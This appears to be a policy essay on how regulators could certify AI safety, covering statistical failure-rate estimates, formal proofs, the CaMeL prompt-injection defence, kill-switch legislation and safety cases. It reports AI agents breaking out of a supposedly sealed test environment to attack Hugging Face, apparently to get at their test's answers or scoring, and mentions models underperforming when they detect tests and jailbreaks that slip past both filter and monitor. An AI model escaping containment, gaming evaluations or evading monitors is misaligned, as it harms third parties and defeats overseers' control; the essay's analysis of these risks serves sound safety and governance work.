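Some evidence supports RoMA's accuracy. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions and calculates the exact share that is unsafe. On six small artificial networks, the two methods' results differed by at most one percentage point.

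Those networks had failure rates between about 10% and 95%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at a failure rate of 50%, but it is 10 million times a limit of one in a billion. The comparison shows that RoMA can estimate the rate of common failures, which simple counting also does well, but it doesn't show that RoMA can estimate the rate of very rare ones.

The researchers also tried both methods on five versions of ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA took under 16 minutes for each, while Exact Count hadn't finished after 24 hours. Without an exact answer, nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates were. These networks have only about 300 neurons each, so exact counting can't be used to check RoMA on a frontier model, which is far larger.

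### Language models, attackers and new uses

The 2025 study also tested RoMA on two versions of BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. Both versions classified film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores weren't normal even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the results of trying every possible one-letter error, at 94.44% against 94.61% for one version and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other.

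When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until they are and stating clearly which inputs the certificate excludes. Disclosing the exclusions is honest, but the statistical method then determines what the regulator can certify. The certificate could exclude inputs with typing errors, for example, even though people will still make them.

RoMA is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a film-review classifier because a chatbot has no fixed list of wrong categories. A tester could have a second model score each answer for harmfulness and apply RoMA to those scores, but the result would also depend on the second model's accuracy. RoMA also needs numerical scores from the system being tested, which Dobriban calls gray-box access. A company that provides only the text of its model's answers doesn't offer this access.

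RoMA also assumes that the changes to an input are random, like scratches on a lens, and Levy and Katz explicitly exclude malicious ones. This assumption suits a camera better than a chatbot, and a certificate based on it doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, because attackers choose their wording deliberately.

The certificate also doesn't cover uses outside the tested domain. A braking camera has one use, so its maker can test it again if the car goes on sale in a snowier country. But users of a general-purpose model find new uses every week without asking the developer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that they haven't solved how to regulate general-purpose models.

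However, their first stage doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could publish a limit of 0.1% for a specific failure in a specific use, and testers could check it by counting failures in a few thousand independent trials. This would be far from one in a billion, but it would provide the number that the EU's AI Act lacks.

### Bounds that don't need a bell curve

Dobriban describes conformal prediction, another way to avoid assuming a normal distribution. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse whenever an answer's risk score is too high, but to refuse no more than 1% of requests. The developer scores the answers to 999 sample prompts, ranks the scores from lowest to highest and sets the limit at the 990th. If the next prompt comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

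The method works whatever the shape of the distribution. But with 999 prompts, the smallest probability it can guarantee is one in 1,000, the chance that the next score is higher than all the others. A guarantee of one in a billion would take about a billion prompts. The sample must also represent future requests, which is hard to ensure for a new model.

The same problem affects ordinary benchmark scores. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Suppose a model gets the same 180 of 200 questions right and the other 20 wrong every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the margin of error for that set is about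 four points either way, and repeating the same 200 questions won't reduce it. A rule with a 90% pass mark needs to specify which of the two accuracies the mark applies to.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale. Like RoMA, their method measures how close each input comes to causing a failure instead of just counting failures.

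Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a model gives a particular bad answer to a particular prompt. A developer can calculate this without waiting for the answer to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer. Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, but a larger set of prompts is likely to include a riskier one.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If only one prompt in n has a score above ψ, then

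> log(1/n) = aψ + b.

The method estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to larger values of n. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt draws the bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
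| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no failures here, but according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

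They also tested a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, much as RoMA does after its transformation. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time. Its forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a set level of risk had an average error of between 3.3 and 4 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the extreme-value method. The experiment isn't a direct test of RoMA, because it compared different prompts rather than altered copies of one input and didn't check for normality first. It is still a good reason to distrust a bell curve when estimating rare failures.

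Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the key word more than half the time. This measure is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but an answer can contain the key word and still be useless.

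The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Because a forecast uses only ten scores, it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of test prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but their results don't show that the line stays straight that far.

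These forecasts also have no confidence bound, so a regulator couldn't use them as a pass mark the way it could use the bound from a clean test run. It could instead require developers to submit a forecast before release and compare it with the results of the first million requests. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer could see the riskiest prompts becoming more dangerous before one succeeded.

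## Mathematical proof and deterministic controls

A statistical certificate rests on a sample, so it always allows for some failures, whereas a mathematical proof can give a deterministic guarantee. A legislature could base a rule on such a proof without choosing a failure rate, because a developer either has a valid proof or doesn't, but it is hard to find a property that is both provable and worth proving.

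### Proofs about a small network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Levy and colleagues later tried RoMA. The system advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft is near. Engineers had replaced its 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict", which means carry on.

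Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, that many encounters with no failures would put the failure rate at no more than about 2 in a million for encounters like the simulated ones, but it couldn't rule out bad advice between the tested points.

Each network has 300 nodes in its hidden layers. A node adds up weighted numbers and passes on the total if it is positive (the node is "on") or zero if it is not (the node is "off"). Once the set of "on" nodes is fixed, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output.

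One of the paper's examples has an input x and two nodes. One node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first result minus the second. An engineer can prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1 by checking four cases. If only the first node is on, the output equals x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output again equals x, which is negative. If both are on or both are off, x must be zero, and so is the output.

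With 300 nodes, however, there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this explosive growth in the worst case. Their algorithm, Reluplex, often avoids it in practice. It lets nodes temporarily break the on-or-off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a node keeps needing repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

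| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
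| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. For the failure in the last row, Reluplex produced an input that triggers it, so the developers could retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The experts had therefore written a requirement they didn't need, even for a system with only five inputs.

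None of this proves that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft move. The proofs have a small gap too, because Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result.

A network of 300 nodes spread evenly over six layers has about 13,000 weights, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Language models also multiply internal values by one another, so knowing which nodes are on doesn't reduce them to linear arithmetic. Researchers have since extended the approach, most recently to image-processing networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), and other tools can handle much larger image classifiers. But those tools mostly prove that small changes to one input don't change the answer. Katz and colleagues could prove the equivalent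 for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the proof requires analysing two copies of the network together.

Faster computers wouldn't solve the other problem, which is defining the property to prove. "Directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles and distances, but nobody can write down the set of token sequences that amount to helping someone build a weapon, so a verifier for a chatbot would have no such definition to work from.

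### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining safety by what happens in the world instead of by what the model writes. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. The certificate can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

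Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 1,000-litre water tank, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. The world model has these assumptions:

- Water enters at no more than 10 litres a minute, and only through the valve.
- The valve takes at most two minutes to close.
- The level sensor is wrong by at most 5 litres.

The AI chooses once a minute whether the valve should be open. After it chooses "open", the next decision is a minute away and the valve may take two more minutes to close, so up to 30 litres can still enter. A short program can therefore check each decision and close the valve whenever the sensor reads above 965 litres. When the program last allowed the valve to be open, the tank held at most 970 litres, and at most 30 have entered since, so the tank can't overflow.

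The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the guarantee would be the same even for a huge non-deterministic model that nobody understands. This is the approach's main attraction for a regulator. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so an inspector would need to understand the specification and the assumptions but not the AI.

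"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and argues that strong guarantees need at least level 8. A standard set of test questions, like the one China uses, would be at level 2.

### Can anyone specify "no harm"?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of the first objection to their approach. They call harm a "vague predicate" because people disagree about borderline cases, and they cite the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the substitute while still doing harm.

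Part of their answer is to choose narrower problems, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. They also recommend conservative specifications, which forbid some safe actions to exclude all unsafe ones. The tank's specification is an example, since it leaves the last 35 litres of capacity unused.

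These suggestions are sensible, but they leave out the general-purpose models that frontier laws are about. Even the synthesiser's guarantee would cover only the pathogens on its list. Whether a new molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can deduce those facts from physics alone.

Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, and that collecting enough data to connect the two is very hard. For example, if rain gets into a tank through a broken lid, the tank can overflow even though the proof that it wouldn't is still valid.

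Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe according to the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

> (1 − ε)^n.

The tank's controller makes 525,600 decisions a year, which gives these results:

| Chance per minute that the world model is wrong | Guaranteed chance of a year without an overflow |
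|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.95% |

This states the guarantee honestly, but someone still has to determine ε. If the only evidence is a record of the model being right, showing that ε is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion minutes, or 5,700 years, without an error. The aviation problem now applies to the assumptions instead of the AI. That may still be progress, because engineers know much more about valves than about language models.

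They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. That may be true, but people might still be unable to check such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and suggest covering a whole set of possible behaviours instead. This works for a water tank, where the set includes every time the owner might draw water. For a chatbot, the set would have to include people who misuse ordinary chemistry lessons, and the chatbot could be proved safe only if it refused to give those lessons to anyone.

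Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Even without a proof, a regulator could require developers to list the assumptions on which their safety claims depend.

### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions, much as the short program checks the tank's valve.

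ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy grids. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

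The programme now concentrates on tools for writing proofs with AI and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded security projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The page doesn't report a finished, verified system. The programme has not yet produced the kind of certificate a law could require, but it runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure.

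The new direction has a better record. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Proving such software correct used to take enormous effort, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce. Under the September 2026 funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams must state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will then attack each verified system.

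The programme originally tried to guarantee what an AI does in the physical world. It now mainly tries to guarantee ordinary software, which has a precise specification. Some of that software could be used to confine an AI.

### Rules outside the model

A developer can often limit what an AI system does without proving anything about the model. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic constraints, which apply to the content of an output, from structural ones, such as a limit on capacity. Ordinary code can enforce a structural limit. Similarly, an agent can't delete files if its account doesn't have permission to.

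Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. The payment program accepts only an order number and an amount, rejects amounts above £50, and stops after ten refunds a day. The shop can't lose more than £500 a day through this program, whatever a customer persuades the model to write. An inspector could confirm this by reading a page of code. The agent may still refund customers who don't deserve it, because whether someone deserves a refund is a semantic question that the program doesn't check.

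Restricting the interface is an example of what programmers call typing. A field that accepts only a whole number from 1 to 50 can't carry a hidden instruction to another program. This guarantee weakens as the agent's job becomes more open-ended and requires free-text fields, which can carry such instructions.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich apply these ideas to a general assistant with a design called CaMeL. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. An assistant that follows it might send private files to a stranger.

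Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, and send the file.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the name and address. It has no access to email or any other tool, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
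3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If an attacker has put a false address for Bob in the notes, the policy can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for such assistants, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. These figures measure usefulness, so the remaining 23% are unsolved tasks, not successful attacks. The security guarantee doesn't depend on how often attacks mislead either model.

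CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change the program written from the user's request, and that data can't go where the policy forbids. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant's answers are true. A hidden instruction can still make the second model summarise an email falsely, because a false summary involves no forbidden action. CaMeL also doesn't stop a user who wants to do harm, and it can't correct a policy that allows too much. The guarantee also assumes that the software has no bugs and that data can't leak through indirect signals. The researchers acknowledge that such leaks remain a risk.

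Even so, excluding a whole class of attacks seems well worth the loss of seven percentage points of usefulness. A regulator could require this kind of separation for agents that handle money or medical records, and an inspector could check it without estimating a failure rate.

### The limits of filtering

No filter can give a similar guarantee about the meaning of everything a general-purpose model reads and writes. Part of the reason is that, as Alan Turing showed in the 1930s, no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The same holds for most questions about what a program does when it runs. So if a model can write programs, no filter can correctly sort all of them into harmful and harmless.

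David Glukhov and colleagues applied this argument to language models in 2023. They added that someone may be able to assemble a harmful whole from individually harmless answers, which a filter can't detect if it judges each answer separately. In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no filter that uses much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Developers prefer such filters because they cost less to run.

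These results concern the worst case and don't show how often a real filter fails. Anthropic's classifiers stopped nearly all attempts in its bounty programme. A filter can also catch all harmful content by blocking whatever it can't analyse, but it then blocks many harmless requests. No filter could meet a law that required it to stop all harmful content and let all harmless content through. The law could instead set a maximum failure rate, or require a short list of permitted outputs where the use is narrow enough.

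### The Hugging Face breach

Isolation avoids the problem of meaning. If a computer has no connection to the outside world, nothing the model on it writes can reach anyone else's machines, so it doesn't matter what the model writes. Developers therefore run their most dangerous tests in closed environments.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment of this kind. In *AI is already too powerful*, Ted Lieu (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, writes that the environment was supposed to be sealed, with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Lieu writes that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed more interested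 in finding out how it was scored.

"No agent can reach the internet from here" is a deterministic claim, so a single escape refutes it. Anyone who relied on it assumed that every way out was closed. None of these accounts describes the environment as formally verified, so the breach is not evidence against proof itself. But a proof would have needed the same kind of assumption about whatever it didn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs assumed was sound.

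An assumption can also become less reliable over time without anyone changing the system. An isolated environment that contained last year's models may not contain this year's, because newer models are better at finding security gaps. A regulator that accepts isolation as a safeguard should therefore want it tested against models at least as capable as those it will hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether a system's assumptions still hold and switch to a safe backup if they don't. This could be a float that cuts off the tank's water supply at 990 litres, or an alarm on any outside connection from a test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

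### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack, although the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its agents. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

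The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

Like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, most of this duty is easy to test with a timed drill. The department would have to add a time limit, because the bill doesn't contain one. It would also have to decide whether the drill includes copies running on other companies' servers.

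Even a switch can fail, and it would take 59 drills in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than one time in 20. A company whose switch failed a drill might not be in violation, since the bill excuses technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as starting a program on someone else's computer.

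The duties triggered by a "covered incident" are much less clear. A company must report one within 15 days, and the department can issue an emergency order only after it determines that one has occurred. The bill limits the term to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

| Event | Covered incident? |
|---|---|
| A model in public use interferes with a lawful shutdown command | Yes |
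| The same model does so in a structured test | No |
| A model in public use conceals an action from a monitor | Yes, however trivial the action |
| A model in public use unintentionally causes nine deaths | Only if another part of the definition applies, such as pursuing an unintended goal |
| Agents leave a test environment and attack another company | Unclear |

The last row describes the event that prompted Nextgov's report. A lawyer for the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". A lawyer for the company could reply that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

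The company could also argue that the bill didn't apply to the model. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and at least one of the models in the July test was unreleased. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, even a newly released flagship would be excluded until the following year. If it applies to a company's AI systems as a whole, OpenAI would be covered.

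The department could settle which companies and models are covered, because the bill requires it to update those definitions by rule every year. It has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exemption. Congress could make the exemption end as soon as an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer outside the test environment. Investigators could usually establish that from network records, without determining what the agents intended.

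## Safety cases and numerical risk limits

A timed shutdown drill, a jailbreak test and a proof about an agent's permissions each cover one part of a model's safety. Someone still has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe enough to release. In nuclear power and offshore oil, British regulators expect the operator to argue first that its system is safe enough, in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured report containing an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

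If a legislature required safety cases, the developer would choose the evidence and explain why it is enough, and a regulator would accept or reject the explanation. The legislature would not have to choose one test or pass mark. A non-deterministic model could comply, because measured failure rates can be part of the evidence. "Safe enough" would stay vague until the regulator ruled on a particular case, but the developer would get that ruling before release rather than after an accident.

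### Piper Alpha and the duty to reduce risk

Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and its inspectors came to rely on written safety cases. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, criticised detailed rules that didn't make operators examine the dangers of the platform as a whole. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody could run a platform in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

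The operator has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, trace this framework to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. ALARP tilts Hand's comparison of a precaution's cost, B, with the expected loss, P × L, towards safety:

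> B < k × P × L, with k greater than 1.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested values of k from 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones. Suppose a precaution costs £30 million and would prevent an expected £10 million of harm. Hand's formula wouldn't require it, but ALARP with a k of 10 would require it at any cost up to £100 million.

The multiplier doesn't help without some estimate of P. Offshore inspectors often don't need the calculation, because they usually start by asking whether an operator follows established good practice. AI developers, however, have little established good practice to follow. Koessler and colleagues also note that critics call ALARP vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and stifled innovation.

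### An example: help with a biological weapon

Safety engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the valve closes within two minutes". Evidence is a test result, a record or an expert's report, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The writer splits a large claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence.

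Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot to the public for a year, and claims that this won't materially increase the chance of someone making a biological weapon. It could argue that the model can't give enough help (inability), that guardrails stop people from getting the help (safeguards), or that staff would catch anyone who got past the guardrails (monitoring). An invented case might look like this:

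| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | The developer has considered every plausible route to a weapon | Review by biologists and security officials | Judgement |
| Inability | Novices with the model do no better at laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine | Trial with 100 people in each group | Statistics |
| Inability | The tasks are as hard as the real steps | Comparison with past weapons programmes | Judgement |
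| Safeguards | Skilled attackers rarely find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours | 30 independent teams, none successful | Statistics |
| Safeguards | Real attackers are no better or more patient than these teams | Threat assessment | Judgement |
| Monitoring | The monitor flags nearly all disguised requests | 100 planted requests, all flagged | Statistics |
| Monitoring | Staff would close the account before the attacker had learned enough | Timed drills and biologists' opinion | Both |

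The statistical rows provide weaker evidence than they appear to. If 10 of 100 people with a search engine succeed and 12 of 100 with the model do, the difference is two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +11. The model might therefore double a novice's chance of success, and a developer that reported "no significant difference" as proof that the model cannot help would be overclaiming. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of the estimate would take about 1,900 people in each group. Even a trial of that size could understate the model's effect if the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

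For the safeguards, 30 failed campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed. The planted requests put the monitor's miss rate at no more than 3%. Multiplying the two gives an attacker at most about a 0.3% chance of getting past both, but only if the two defences fail independently. A jailbreak that disguises the request as a word puzzle might get past both the filter and the monitor, and then the combined figure could be close to 9.5%.

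The judgements in these rows would be needed even without a safety case. A legal pass mark for jailbreak tests would also depend on the assumption that the testers resemble real attackers, but nobody would have to write that assumption down or defend it. In a safety case, an assessor who rejects the assumption can see which conclusions depend on it. Here the safeguards argument would fail, but the inability argument, if sound, would still hold.

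### Work at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has helped to write templates for safety cases. In 2024 its researchers and others, including staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published one for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A person using the template lists the ways a model could help an attacker, derives test tasks from each, sets the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. The template shows where each piece of evidence goes, but it does not define how much cyber risk is acceptable.

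Its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse has a similar structure. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and then argues that this is sufficient. Planning the reassessment matters because attacks improve. The automated jailbreaking technique that AISI announced in February 2026 would have been a reason to reopen any safety case that relied on how long human experts needed to find a jailbreak.

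A worked example published in May 2025 by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them at AISI, addresses the lack of an obvious pass mark for expert hours. A hypothetical developer pays red-teamers to attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need. It enters that figure into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the effort required would deter people who want to misuse the assistant. The developer keeps testing after release, so a new jailbreak raises the estimated risk and prompts a response. This improves on reporting hours alone, but somebody still has to guess how many people would attempt misuse and how soon they would give up.

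### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most writing on safety cases concerns the release of a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies them earlier, to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

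OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should check that training tasks don't reward cheating, test sandboxes by having partly trained models attack them, and keep transcripts of agents' work in storage that nobody can edit. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, each with a veto, should review each safety case, and that their performance reviews should reflect its quality. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

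An inspector could check several of these measures in an afternoon, for example by trying to alter a stored transcript or by setting off an alert and ignoring it. The proposal is much less specific about what would make a safety case good enough. OpenAI wants a monitor with "high recall", meaning one that catches a large share of misaligned actions. Developers could use that term for a monitor that misses 1,000 of 10,000 such actions (90% recall) or one that misses 10 (99.9%). The guidelines also don't cover models that employees or customers are already using.

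OpenAI was still writing the underlying framework when it published the guidelines, but it soon began to use safety cases itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November for halting jobs on its research computers. Every research job that runs agents must have an approved safety case, and once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The software makes it easy to enforce the requirement that each job have a safety case, but it can't assess how carefully the case was made.

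Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The foundation controls the company, so none of these reviewers is an outsider.

### Confirmation bias and inexpert assessors

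People who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

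Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He suggested, among other things, calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and the usual remedy for bias is to test whether the argument is defensible by having someone attack it. A regulator could require the developer to pay a separate team to find the weakest claim, and to publish the team's objections next to the replies. OpenAI's vetoes are a mild version of this, since one sceptical manager can stop a run, but managers whose careers depend on the next model are poorly suited to the role.

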